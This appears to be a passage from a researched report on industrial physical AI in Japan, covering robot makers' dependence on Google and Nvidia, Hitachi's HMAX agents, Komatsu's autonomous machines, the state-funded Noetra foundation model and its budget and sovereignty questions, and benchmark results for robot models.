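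The comparison with phone makers that use Android is useful but imperfect. A robot arm that freezes can stop a car factory, which is much more serious than a frozen phone, and the customer will call the company that maintains the arm. Fanuc also keeps the controller, the motors and the safety limits, so it gives up much less of the machine than a phone maker does. Fanuc has refused exclusivity, so Google has to compete with Nvidia and others for a place on its robots.

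Fanuc's answer is to sell software as well. It told investors in July that standard packages, including physical AI modules and common applications, could improve its profitability. This is plausible for jobs such as loading machine tools, where Fanuc knows both the robot and the machine tool better than Google does. It is less convincing for a general model that can pick up anything, because such a model needs far more data and computing than a robot maker normally has. Yamashita says Fanuc has chosen not to set up a dedicated AI unit.

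Yaskawa is better protected in one respect, because it develops its own AI models for MOTOMAN NEXT. But those models run on Nvidia's processor, and Yaskawa's simulator uses Nvidia's software. Fanuc, ABB and KUKA are also adding Nvidia's Jetson computers to their controllers, so the computer won't give any of them an advantage. Yaskawa has to make models that customers prefer to the open ones they could download and run on the same machine, which will become harder as open models improve.

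Kawasaki relies on partners for more pieces than Fanuc or Yaskawa does, including the AI, the cloud and the link to patients' records. It may still have the safest position if its hospital plan works. Hospitals are slow to approve and replace equipment, and one that trusts Kawasaki's machines around its patients is unlikely to switch to another company's slightly better model.

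## What are Hitachi and Komatsu planning?

Hitachi is using Nvidia's models and agent software to build software meant to run more of a railway, factory or building by itself. Komatsu has 1,000 very large driverless trucks in mines and is now automating bulldozers and excavators, mostly with partners other than Nvidia.

### What HMAX does today

HMAX is Hitachi's range of AI services for infrastructure. Hitachi's rail business introduced it in 2024 to look after trains, signals and track. *Inside Hitachi's HMAX Project* (Kurasawa, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Hitachi brought together about 40 people, mainly senior business leaders, to plan how to spread HMAX across the group. That is a big job because Hitachi is by far the largest of the six companies, with revenue of 10.6 trillion yen in the year to March 2026 and about 290,000 employees. HMAX now has three parts, covering transport,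 energy and industry (buildings as well as factories).

Hitachi (2026) has published results from several customers:

| Where | What the service does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,000 trains | Monitors equipment and forecasts when it will need maintenance | Up to 15% lower maintenance costs; 15% less energy |
| ERG, an Italian renewable energy company | Digital services for its equipment | 35% less time spent on site inspections |
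| Baltic Cable, a power link between Germany and Sweden | A digital twin of the high-voltage system | 90% shorter response time to incidents |
| A trial with Daikin, which makes air conditioners | An AI agent that diagnoses equipment failures | A cause and remedy within 10 seconds, with over 90% accuracy |

These figures come from Hitachi, which doesn't explain what it compared them with. "Up to 15%" is presumably the best result on any fleet rather than the average. The two energy customers may well have bought their services before Hitachi put them under the HMAX name. Even so, 2,000 trains is far more than a pilot would cover.

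HMAX mostly produces advice. On the railways, it recommends when to do maintenance, and staff act on the recommendation through their existing procedures. The agent in the Daikin trial also leaves the repair to a technician. Slides by Hitachi's Yoshimura (2026) describe the aim of this kind of agent as analysing new failures, which is harder than looking up similar past cases. If physical AI is judged by how much of a machine's movement a trained model decides, HMAX is at a very early stage.

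### Adding a supervisor

Hitachi's July project with Nvidia is meant to move HMAX from giving advice to controlling machines. A supervising AI agent would direct machines from Hitachi and other manufacturers. The test equipment includes control valves, four-legged robots and small camera robots, so the project covers a wider range of machinery than Fujitsu's platform, which is mainly for robots.

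The supervising agent needs information about how a railway or power plant works. Hitachi plans to supply it through its Integrated World Infrastructure Model (IWIM), which it announced in November 2025. IWIM draws on the company's experience of designing, building and operating infrastructure. It might include how hot a transformer can safely get, or which equipment has to be switched off before anyone opens a panel.

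Nvidia's Agent Toolkit provides the software for using this knowledge. NemoClaw is a template for building agents, and OpenShell runs them in a closed environment and controls what they can access outside it. Nemotron models interpret data from cameras and other sensors. Cosmos would help predict what a command will do before a real machine carries it out.

Hitachi is testing the combination in three ways. One test connects IWIM to Cosmos so that a simulation can catch unsafe orders, including those caused by a hallucination (a confident but false output from an AI model). Another checks whether the supervising agent can delegate work through open protocols without leaking confidential data. In the third, Nemotron runs on computers near the machines, where it monitors a site and helps control equipment as different as a valve and a walking robot. Hitachi set no accuracy target or end date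 for any of these tests, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether they succeed.

Hitachi also plans to send engineers, many of them from its American software subsidiary, GlobalLogic, to work at customers' sites. They will help connect old equipment and new robots to the platform, which suggests that each installation will still need a lot of custom work.

### From a worn bearing to a checked repair

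Train sensors can produce a lot of data, so HMAX processes it on board and sends only the relevant part to the control centre. For example, a vibration sensor near an axle can pick up signs of wear in a wheel bearing. If it takes 10,000 measurements a second, at two bytes each, it produces about 1.7 GB of data a day. Fifty such sensors would produce about 86 GB per train each day. In January Hitachi planned to use IGX Thor, Nvidia's edge computer for industrial equipment, for the on-board processing.

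At the control centre, HMAX combines the alert with data from the rest of the train, the signals and the track. This could rule out a rough stretch of rail as the cause, since that would shake every train that passed over it. HMAX then forecasts how the bearing will wear and recommends when to replace it. A planner makes the decision, and a technician replaces the bearing.

Hitachi has also been testing an AI agent that checks repairs. Maintenance staff upload photos from before and after a job, and the agent warns them if something isn't back as it should be (Hitachi, 2025). Engineers set up the agent by describing inspection points and past mistakes in ordinary language. Hitachi was considering the method for thousands of units a year, which currently need several technicians and a final check by an experienced inspector. For the train, the agent might warn the technician that a bolt is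 missing from the bearing cover.

With the July platform, the supervising agent could check the initial assessment before anyone takes the train out of service. It might check IWIM's safety rules, simulate a camera robot's route, and then send the robot under the train at the depot.

A second check would be useful because even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. In a hypothetical fleet with 64,000 bearings, 64 of them faulty, a detector that catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy bearings would raise about 700 alerts, of which only 61 would be real. If a camera robot with the same error rates then inspected all 700, about 64 alerts would remain, 58 of them real. But the two checks together would miss six faults, compared with three for the detector alone. The calculation assumes that the detector and the robot make unrelated mistakes,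 which is optimistic if Hitachi trains both on the same few examples of worn bearings.

The same sequence could work in buildings, where a camera detects water under a pump and the supervising agent closes a valve. Nvidia says several HMAX products already use its video agents to find problems in buildings and on railways.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

An AI system that closes a valve itself is riskier than one that recommends that somebody close it. Nvidia's Deepu Talla has said that building management needs "six nines" of accuracy, or 99.9999%, while self-driving cars need ten nines and surgical robots fifteen, according to Digital Today. These figures mean little without a unit. At six nines, a building system would make a mistake about every 12 days if it made one decision a second, but about once in 114 years if it made one an hour.

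At just over 90% accuracy, the agent in the Daikin trial is reliable enough to help a technician who can recognise a bad suggestion, but not to operate a valve unsupervised.

Nvidia proposes running millions of tests in simulation, without stopping a real train or factory. Three million independent tests without a failure would give engineers about 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million. Simulation is therefore a practical way to check for six nines of reliability, but fifteen nines would require far too many tests. The result also depends on how realistic the simulation is, and Nvidia warns against treating Cosmos's output as physically accurate. IWIM would have to catch the cases that Cosmos gets wrong, and Hitachi hasn't explained in detail how IWIM would do so.

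A shortage of training data is another problem. Railways and power companies try to prevent faults, so they have few recordings of them. Hitachi and Nvidia want to supplement real sensor data with synthetic data from Cosmos. This should work better for visible faults, such as a cracked panel, than for the vibration of a worn bearing, because Cosmos was trained mainly on images and video.

Much of the equipment is also decades old and poorly connected, and the industries are heavily regulated. In rail and energy, Hitachi expects to need a record of how the AI reached each decision and a way for people to stop or change it. The most likely early uses are therefore those where a mistake does little harm, such as sending a robot to take a photo.

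### Is Komatsu working with Nvidia?

Komatsu doesn't appear to have issued any statement about Nvidia in July 2026. Its 31 July announcement about autonomous bulldozers and excavators doesn't mention Nvidia. Reports that Komatsu plans to join the Cosmos Coalition conflict with Nvidia's list. News On Japan reported that Komatsu was exploring the technology for machines that have to recognise workers, vehicles, terrain and unexpected obstacles. That is plausible, but the article named no project.

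According to Mining Magazine's *Komatsu taps Nvidia AI partnership*, Huang announced at an earlier Nvidia conference in Japan that Komatsu would use Nvidia's graphics processors. Komatsu may still use them, but that agreement isn't evidence that the companies have made a new one.

Komatsu probably hasn't invested in Noetra, the state-backed AI company, either. Noetra has 44 investors and lists 42 of them as "major participating companies". The list includes Hitachi, Fanuc, Fujitsu, Kawasaki and Yaskawa, but not Komatsu. Komatsu could be one of the two unlisted investors, although it would be odd to leave out such a large manufacturer.

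### A thousand driverless trucks

Komatsu has sold autonomous mining trucks since 2008. In April 2026, it commissioned its 1,000th "ultra-class" autonomous truck, a 290-tonne-capacity model, at Nevada Gold Mines in the United States (Komatsu, 2026). Customers using its autonomous system, FrontRunner, have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material in North and South America, Australia and Europe, equivalent to about 40 million full loads for a truck of that capacity.

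Few physical AI products have a comparable record, and Komatsu built most of it before foundation models for robots existed. A haul truck drives along mapped roads on a site closed to the public. It uses satellite positioning to find its location, central software assigns its route, and it can stop if its sensors detect an obstacle.

Quarries and construction sites are smaller and change more often, and here Komatsu relies on several other companies for the driving software:

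| Machines | Software partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-class mining trucks | None; Komatsu's own FrontRunner | 1,000 commissioned |
| HD605-10 quarry truck | Pronto, an American start-up | Pilots in the United States |
| Three dump truck models | TIER IV, a Japanese self-driving company | In development, for use from 2027 |
| Bulldozers and excavators | AIM Intelligent Machines, an American start-up | Working at customers' sites in the United States; planned for Japan from 2027 |

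Komatsu first demonstrated the Pronto system in public at its test site in Arizona, according to SAE International's *AUTONOMOUS QUARRY HAULAGE in high demand* (2025). Komatsu's work with TIER IV started in September 2025 with two trucks for Japanese sites, one carrying 40 tonnes and the other about 94. Komatsu (2025) chose TIER IV for its experience with road vehicles and its leading role in Autoware, an open-source driving system. EARTHBRAIN, a Komatsu subsidiary, is developing the fleet management software. By November 2026, the plan had grown to three truck models and included North America, according to TIER IV (2026).

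Komatsu also made a deal with the American software company Applied Intuition in September 2025 on autonomous mining machines, and it wants a single vehicle and autonomy platform for mining. For now, its construction machines use systems from separate suppliers. This lets Komatsu choose a specialist for each job, but a contractor with driverless trucks and excavators on one site will need the two systems to work together.

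### Why digging is harder than driving

A truck mostly has to follow its route and avoid hitting anything. An excavator has to push its bucket through material that pushes back, and the resistance is hard to predict. A simplified textbook estimate of the force on a flat blade moving through soil is

F = w(ρgd²N₁ + cdN₂)

where w is the width of the blade, d is the depth of the cut, ρ is the density of the soil, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and c is the soil's cohesion, or how strongly it sticks together. N₁ and N₂ are numbers that depend on the angle of the blade and the friction in the soil.

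Dry sand has almost no cohesion, so only the first term matters, and cutting twice as deep takes four times the force. It takes only about twice the force in stiff clay, where the second term dominates. A machine that has learned to dig in sand could therefore badly misestimate the force needed in clay. Real ground is even harder to predict because it may change from sand to clay within a metre, rain alters both, and a buried rock can stop the bucket altogether.

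The ground also has no fixed shape. A robot picking brackets from a bin can compare what it sees with a CAD model of the part, but each scoop of soil leaves a new surface, and loose material may slide back into the hole. Cameras can't see buried pipes. Simulation helps less than it does for rigid parts, because a realistic pile of soil has millions of grains pressing against one another.

Komatsu's partnership with AIM avoids some of this difficulty by giving the machine a clear target. A contractor uses Smart Construction, Komatsu's software for planning and managing sites, to define the finished shape of the ground. AIM's software then works out the method and the route, and the bulldozer or excavator does the work. The software can't use the target to predict how the next scoop will behave, but it can compare the ground with the plan and correct an uneven cut on the next pass.

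According to Komatsu's announcement, the partnership has reached commercial use in the United States. AIM's equipment can be added to existing machines, so contractors don't have to replace a fleet to try it. Komatsu named no customers and gave no figures for the number of machines, their speed or how often a person has to step in. It is also unclear which jobs the machines do. Levelling a large empty site is much easier than digging beside a gas main with workers nearby, so even a successful product could be limited to simpler jobs for years.

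### Caterpillar's agreement with Nvidia

Komatsu's American rival Caterpillar has a much clearer relationship with Nvidia. In January 2026 it agreed to use Nvidia's Jetson Thor computers in its machines, Nvidia's speech models in an AI assistant, and Nvidia's technology in its factories and supply chain, according to Quinn (2026), in *Caterpillar, NVIDIA Partner to Use AI in Heavy Industry*. The computers will process sensor data on the machine and support in-cab assistants and recommendations that help with autonomous operation, according to IPLOCA's *Caterpillar teams with NVIDIA to revolutionize heavy industry with physical AI*, so some of these features would help drivers rather than replace them.

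Caterpillar also announced plans in January for autonomous construction excavators, loaders, haul trucks, bulldozers and compactors (Edstrom, 2026, *Caterpillar AI Collaboration On Mining And Construction*). In September it added a partnership with FieldAI, an American robotics company backed by Nvidia's venture arm. The partnership's early uses are inspecting sites and building digital twins of them, which are less directly related to digging than AIM's work.

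A contractor in the United States who wants a driverless bulldozer soon may find Komatsu's offer with AIM more practical than Caterpillar's, since its machines are already working for customers. Caterpillar could benefit later if foundation models become good at digging, because it could use software updates to improve machines that already have a powerful computer on board. Komatsu could fit similar computers, but it has less control over AIM. A system that AIM can add to existing machines might also work on a competitor's bulldozer.

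## What is the Japanese state paying for, and how dependent on Nvidia does it become?

The Japanese government is paying Noetra, a company with 44 Japanese investors, to train a foundation model for physical AI that other Japanese companies can adapt. It has budgeted 387.3 billion yen (about 2.4 billion dollars) for the first year. The widely reported total of 1 trillion yen is planned but not committed. Japanese organisations will control the model and the factory data, but Noetra intends to train the model on Nvidia's chips, which would be very expensive to replace.

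### FRONTia and Noetra

FRONTia is a project of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to develop multimodal foundation models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text, video and sound. NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial research, manages its funding. In June 2026, NEDO chose a joint proposal from Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST).

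Sony Group, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are Noetra's core members. The other investors include Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, as well as steelmakers, machine-tool makers and Japan's three largest banks. *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, describes the companies' stakes as modest.

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, is a SoftBank executive who led the development of Sarashina, a Japanese language model. Daisuke Okanohara of Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company with its own language model, leads the technical work. IDC considers this a strong team because few people in Japan have built a foundation model from scratch. According to GENIAC (2026), Noetra planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in the year to March 2027. It still had to hire many of them.

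AIST runs a parallel research programme on efficient learning, vision, speech, robotics and AI agents. Academics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh lead the work on speech and agents. The foreign help is deliberate. NEDO warns in its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), that research by Japanese companies alone may reach a limit.

Noetra plans three stages:

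| Stage | What the model should handle | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | Japanese text, logic and instructions | In phases from the year to March 2027 |
| "Omni-modal" model | Text, images, video and sound together | By the year to March 2029 |
| "Real-world Native AI" | Space and physical properties as well | The year to March 2031 |

For the bin of loose brackets, the reasoning model could interpret the order, and the omni-modal model could find the brackets in a camera image. The last model should also predict how the heap will slide when the robot pulls one out. According to the project's basic plan, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, NEDO wants the 2029 version to generate synthetic data that other companies can use to train their own models. NEDO has set no performance score for 2029 or 2031 because it thinks good multimodal benchmarks don't exist yet, and it will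 revise the targets every year. That is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it makes failure harder to identify.

METI's modest first goal is for Noetra to match the open models that Japanese companies already use, according to its evaluation plan, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026). Those models will probably keep improving while Noetra catches up. By fiscal 2030, METI wants at least 80% of the companies that receive certain state support for physical AI to be using Noetra's models or synthetic data from them. This is a weak test because a ministry can easily influence companies it funds. Use by companies that receive no state money would be much better evidence.

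### Japan's AI Robotics Strategy

FRONTia is part of a wider plan, the *AI Robotics Strategy*, which the government adopted in March 2026 and amended in May. The strategy is meant to make Japan a third centre of robotics alongside the United States and China. By 2040 the government wants Japanese companies to have more than 30% of the world market, worth about 20 trillion yen, and its policy package sets a target of 10 million AI robots at work in Japan.

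The 20 trillion yen is an ambition rather than a forecast of Japanese sales. METI calculated it as a share of just over 30% of the world market, which the consultancy McKinsey estimated would reach about 60 trillion yen in 2040.

The strategy relies on a cycle in which companies install robots, collect data from them, and use the data to make the next robots better and cheaper. The government plans to support robot makers, including with the mass production of motors, gears and sensors. To increase demand, it has set installation targets for 18 fields, beginning with jobs such as inspection, carrying, cleaning and welding.

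Noetra's model is meant as a base for other models and won't necessarily control a robot itself. The state is separately supporting a robot foundation model by AIRoA, the AI robotics association. AIRoA plans to publish an open-source test version around June 2027, so a factory might use its model long before Noetra's final one exists.

### Is it really 1 trillion yen?

The first-year figure is correct. METI's budget for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, includes 387.3 billion yen for the project. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* puts the government's total AI budget for the year at 502.7 billion yen, so the project accounts for 77% of it.

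The official documents also contain two slightly lower figures. NEDO set a limit of 383.4 billion yen per proposal for the first year, and a diagram in METI's evaluation plan shows 378.3 billion. NEDO may have kept some money for surveys and administration, but neither body explains the differences, which are less than 3%.

The 1 trillion yen total is much less certain. In December 2025, Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* reported that the government planned to spend it over five years. IDC now writes that the project "commits" this sum, which is too strong. In its call for proposals, NEDO asked applicants to suggest their own provisional five-year total. The first contract runs only to March 2028, and every year a panel of outside experts will help NEDO decide whether to continue, change or stop the work.

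If the state spends 1 trillion yen, about 613 billion will remain for the last four years, or 153 billion a year. A large first payment would make sense for a project that has to buy a lot of equipment early. Money may also be plentiful next year, since METI planned to request 7.7 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, more than half of it under a new category with no preset ceiling that covers AI and semiconductors, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*.

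Politicians also mention much larger sums, which include private investment. Prime Minister Takaichi expects 80 trillion yen of investment in physical AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040, according to GENIAC (2026), while Asia Times gives 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI alone.

NEDO is commissioning Noetra's work, so it pays the costs and owns most of the results, although Asia Times describes the payments as subsidies. NEDO says it is paying in full because private companies in Japan may be unable to afford so many processors by themselves, and because the market for a general foundation model depends partly on foreign governments, which can apply their trade controls outside their own borders.

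Under the contract terms, Noetra can charge the project for construction, salaries, and machines that it buys or rents. NEDO will own any lasting equipment that costs 500,000 yen or more, so it would own the data centre's processors if Noetra bought them with project money. Neither NEDO nor Noetra has published how much of the data centre the state will pay for. Salaries can't account for much of the first-year budget, because even at 30 million yen each, 100 engineers would cost 3 billion yen, less than 1% of it. IDC also thinks most of the money is for infrastructure.

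### The data centre

According to Nvidia (2026), the planned data centre will contain 27,500 of its Rubin graphics processors (GPUs) and 13,750 of its general-purpose Vera processors. Nvidia's racks for these chips hold 72 GPUs each, so the centre will need about 382 racks. IDC puts the centre's theoretical performance at at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0, Japan's leading AI computing platform.

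Nvidia gives the capacity as 140 megawatts, which works out as

140,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,500 GPUs ≈ 5.1 kilowatts per GPU

A GPU itself uses much less than this, because the figure also covers its share of the general-purpose processors, networking, cooling and the building. At full power all year, the centre would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly 25 billion yen at 20 yen per kilowatt-hour.

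METI nevertheless counts FRONTia as spending on the "green transformation", its programme for cutting carbon emissions, which seems odd. NEDO argues that Japan produces little of its own energy and needs models that use less power, and that foreign developers may not prioritise this. METI hopes AI will help cut Japan's emissions by about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. If generating the data centre's electricity emitted 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the centre would add about half a million tonnes a year, less than 1% of the hoped-for cut. But METI's target covers the use of AI across industry, transport and buildings, so it provides little evidence that Noetra's model would reduce emissions by more than it adds.

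Construction should start in April 2027, and the centre should open in June 2028. That is three months after Noetra's first contract with NEDO expires, so NEDO will have to decide whether to continue before Noetra has trained anything there. Noetra will have about nine months to use the centre before NEDO's second-stage deadline in March 2029. A serious construction delay would force Noetra to train much of that stage's model elsewhere.

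Until the centre opens, Noetra will use computers run by providers based in Japan. Its launch announcement doesn't name them, but SoftBank is probably one, because its chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, promised to provide AI infrastructure. *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?* (Hamamoto, 2026) discusses a computing base in Sakai, near Osaka. SoftBank's data centres already use Nvidia's processors, so Noetra will probably start depending on Nvidia well before 2028.

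As of early December 2026, Noetra doesn't appear to have released a model. It still has time, because METI expects at least one set of trained weights each fiscal year and the current fiscal year ends in March. NEDO had planned to sign the contract only in late August. METI also wants the project's research partnerships to produce 30 papers at major conferences this year, but a usable model would be a more convincing result.

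### Who would control what?

Supporters of the project want Japan to stop relying on foreign AI. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty Just Grew a Body* argues that a country has a national-security problem if it rents the AI that runs its machines from a few American laboratories. Jensen Huang made a similar argument in Tokyo, saying that Japan "should not outsource its national intellectual capital".

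Critics reply that Japan is only shifting its dependence elsewhere. The Next Web points out that Nvidia's open models run best on Nvidia's own hardware. Nvidia will supply the processors, racks, network and overall design for Noetra's data centre, and it wants developers to use Noetra's models alongside Nvidia's software.

Both sides are right about different parts of the system:

| Layer | Who controls it | Possible replacement | Cost of switching |
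|---|---|---|---|
| Factory data | The companies that record it | None needed | None |
| Noetra's models | NEDO, through its intellectual property | None needed | None |
| Nvidia's open models | Nvidia sets the licence; users keep their copies | Other open models, or eventually Noetra's | New training and testing for each application |
| Training software | Mostly Nvidia | Open-source tools and other chipmakers' software | Perhaps a year's work for dozens of engineers |
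| Chips and networking | Nvidia | AMD or Google; Japanese chips for some uses | Hundreds of billions of yen |
| Permission to export | The United States | None for American chips | Money can't solve it |

Supporters have a strong case on data, because buying a processor from Nvidia doesn't give Nvidia the data processed on it, and Noetra plans to do its computing in Japan. A company can still give data away under another agreement, such as Fanuc's with Google, but that would be its own choice.

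**Noetra's models.** Japanese companies usually keep the rights to inventions they make with state money, but NEDO has suspended this rule for Noetra because it wants the model to serve as shared infrastructure. Its contract terms, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款（開発枠用）* (2026), transfer patents, software and databases to the agency free of charge. The terms don't list trained weights, but these presumably count as software or as know-how, which the agency can also claim.

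The same terms allow some exclusivity. An inventor's employer can apply for a preferential licence, normally for up to five years, during which NEDO will not grant new licences to anyone else. If a Noetra engineer found a better way to predict when a bracket will slip, the engineer's employer could in principle keep its rivals from using it until the 2030s. NEDO has to approve each application and can shorten the period, so the amount of exclusivity companies get depends largely on how strict NEDO is.

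Nvidia calls Noetra's planned models "open", but they seem to be open in a narrower sense than Cosmos is. In its project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, NEDO promises to release the trained weights within Japan, so a German or Korean robot maker might not be able to use them. This restriction would suit a policy meant to help Japanese industry, but it would be hard to enforce once hundreds of companies had downloaded the weights.

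A factory that has downloaded Nvidia's Cosmos or GR00T models can keep using its copy offline, provided it follows the licence. Nvidia could attach worse terms to the next version or not release one. The factory's robots would still work, but with an ageing model.

Nvidia itself relied on a foreign company in this way when it built the larger Cosmos 3 models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Alibaba can't switch off Cosmos, and Nvidia could start from a different model next time. Dependence on an open model is real but fairly mild, much milder than dependence on a model that another company runs on its own servers.

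Engineers program Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, the company's own software system. Much AI code uses open-source tools that also run on other chips, but the parts that engineers have tuned for speed usually need rewriting to run on them. If this took 50 engineers a year, at 20 million yen each, it would cost 1 billion yen, a trivial amount for FRONTia. But 50 people are half of Noetra's planned technical staff, and they would spend that year rebuilding software that already worked on Nvidia's GPUs.

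The chips are much harder to replace. If Noetra spent its entire first-year budget on the data centre, it would have about 14 million yen per GPU for everything, including the building. If the computing equipment took 10 million yen of that, replacing it all would cost 275 billion yen. Buying from AMD or Google would still leave Japan dependent on American companies, though having two suppliers would help it bargain.

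Japan has some chip designers of its own. Preferred Networks makes the MN-Core series of AI processors and expects to launch the next generation in 2027, after which it and Toyota plan to test them in robots. Such chips are a more realistic choice for running finished models than for training the largest ones. They could still make Japan much less dependent on Nvidia, because a factory has to run its model every day, while Noetra can tolerate a delay in training the next version. METI is also investing 150 billion yen this year in mass production of next-generation semiconductors, but new production lines take years to become competitive.

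Regularly testing its software on a small number of non-Nvidia chips would be a cheap precaution for Noetra. It would make the next order more competitive, though it wouldn't make the 27,500 GPUs any easier to replace.

**Export rules.** Tamba told Asia Times that if a foreign AI controls a production line and a change in foreign law suddenly restricts its use, the line could stop. A Japanese model on a computer inside the factory is a good solution to this problem, even if Nvidia made the computer.

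Buying more chips remains a problem because the United States restricts exports of advanced processors. Japan is a close ally, but the US government could still change its rules or delay shipments. Noetra is most exposed while it waits for delivery, before the data centre opens. After that, an export ban would reduce the centre's capacity gradually. If 5% of the remaining GPUs failed each year and Nvidia couldn't send replacements, the centre would still have about 86% of them after three years (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

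Under Japan's own export rules, Noetra and AIST may also need a permit to share certain technology with people abroad. NEDO warns in its call for proposals that teaching and joint research can count as exports. Strict enforcement would make it harder to work with the researchers in Pittsburgh.

The critics are right that Japan will depend heavily on Nvidia for training, and the supporters are right that neither Nvidia nor Washington could easily switch off the finished model. For a factory manager, being able to keep using the model is more important than the dependence in training, but the reverse is true for a government that hopes to train a larger model every few years.

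### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia's revenue was 115.8 billion dollars in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Noetra's order is tiny by comparison. Even if FRONTia's whole first-year budget went to Nvidia, it would equal about two days of the company's revenue. The same budget is more than half the size of Japan's entire AI infrastructure market in 2025, according to IDC. Noetra is a huge customer by Japanese standards but has little power to demand better terms from Nvidia.

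The robots are not an especially large market for Nvidia either. If Japan reached its target of 10 million AI robots by 2040 and each contained a $1,000 Nvidia computer, the computers would bring in $10 billion over more than a decade, or about eight days of Nvidia's current revenue.

Training and testing the models for those robots could be worth far more. A company that adapts Cosmos, generates synthetic video and runs thousands of simulated bins at once needs data-centre processors for all of it, so Nvidia can afford to give its models away. If more manufacturers try physical AI because open models are available, many of them will train on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia will gain even if they later switch to Noetra's model.

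Sovereignty is also good for Nvidia's sales, because ten countries that each train their own model need many more chips than ten that rent the same one from an American laboratory. Nvidia has made a similar case in Europe, where it recently presented 35 new AI supercomputers, according to The Next Web. Huang's argument could still be right, but Japanese officials should treat it as advice from a supplier.

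Nvidia has little reason to cut off Japan, which is paying it to build a showcase for national AI, and it would lose a lot of trust elsewhere if it did. The more likely dangers are high prices, or software that works a little worse each year on other companies' chips.

### Will 44 owners share their factory data?

Japan has more control over the data than over any other part of the project, but each of Noetra's investors controls its own, and many of them compete. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki all sell robots, and DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak all sell machine tools. Nippon Steel, JFE Steel and Kobe Steel could each learn a good deal from the others' furnace data.

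IDC thinks the project will work only if these companies contribute their own data, and that they won't do so without firm rules on where Noetra stores it and who can see it. Separate computers and strict access controls would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it, because a trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, and NEDO wants to distribute the weights widely.

The incentives are a bigger problem. Suppose recordings from Fanuc would make the model worth 100 million yen more to each of the 44 investors, or 4.4 billion yen in total, but would cost Fanuc 300 million yen by helping its rivals. Sharing would benefit the group, but Fanuc would lose 200 million yen. Fanuc could keep its recordings and still use the finished model, since NEDO wants Japanese developers in general to have access. Noetra would therefore have to pay for data or give contributors something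 extra, such as earlier access or a say in which tasks it works on.

IDC warns that if every owner uses its say in the work to push for its own products, Noetra could end up with a model that is "optimal for no one". For example, a robot maker wants good predictions of contact and friction, which are of no use to a bank. With so many owners, Tamba and Okanohara will need to refuse many requests.

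But IDC may exaggerate how much secret data the shared model needs. METI's plan puts Noetra's general model at the bottom, models for particular industries above it, and models for single companies at the top. Fanuc could download the general model and train it further on its own computers, without showing the recordings to anyone. The shared model needs to learn how objects behave in general more than it needs the settings of a particular production line.

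The government is also looking for such data outside the group of owners. At a workshop in July, a METI official described plans to build datasets on friction and touch through GENIAC, the ministry's generative AI programme. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has suggested using data from elderly care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Rivalry is less of an obstacle in those areas, but data from a damaged reactor won't be much use for training a robot to sort brackets.

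The investors will probably share recordings of routine work and withhold any that reveal failures or special methods. Recordings of failures are very useful for training, but Noetra can stage failures, as the Siemens team in Erlangen did. If an hour of usable recordings cost 100,000 yen, 1% of FRONTia's first-year budget would buy almost 39,000 hours, about seven times as much robot data as Nvidia used to train Cosmos 3.

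## How well do learned robot models work in practice?

Learned robot models can now pick up familiar objects fairly dependably. But in independent tests on real arms, they have been slow, and their results change a lot when the objects are new or the camera has moved. The systems that succeed more than 99% of the time are mostly purpose-built for warehouses. Robots that run general models also do paid work, but with people on call to take over. Scores are rising quickly, so a result from 2025 is a poor guide to a model released this autumn.

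### Nvidia's own results

Cosmos 3 does best at making video. In Nvidia's technical report, *Cosmos 3*, the largest version scores 80.0 for video generated from text, slightly ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 79.1. A more useful test for robotics gives the model one camera image and the arm's next 16 movements, then compares the frames it predicts with what the camera recorded. The measure is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² ÷ E)

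where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the average squared error. Cosmos 3 reached 26.0 decibels and a rival model, Ctrl-World, 23.0. Three decibels means about half the squared error. But a model can get nearly every pixel right and still be wrong about the few that show whether the gripper is holding the bracket.

The model scores much lower when it has to control an arm. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks, the Nano version succeeded in 39.7% of attempts with detailed instructions and 20.6% with vague ones. On the most complex tasks, it succeeded in only 4.1% of attempts with vague instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which Siemens adapted in Erlangen, succeeded in 28.1% of attempts with detailed instructions.

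Nvidia's highest simulated score is probably the least informative. After a short period of extra training, Cosmos 3 completed 97.4% of 500 attempts on LIBERO-10, a simulated test. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) notes that a model with only 0.54 million parameters has scored 95.1% on LIBERO, and that policies scoring above 90% have fallen below 30% after modest changes to the scene. Nvidia itself warns that a model tested in the simulator it trained in may only have memorised the setup.

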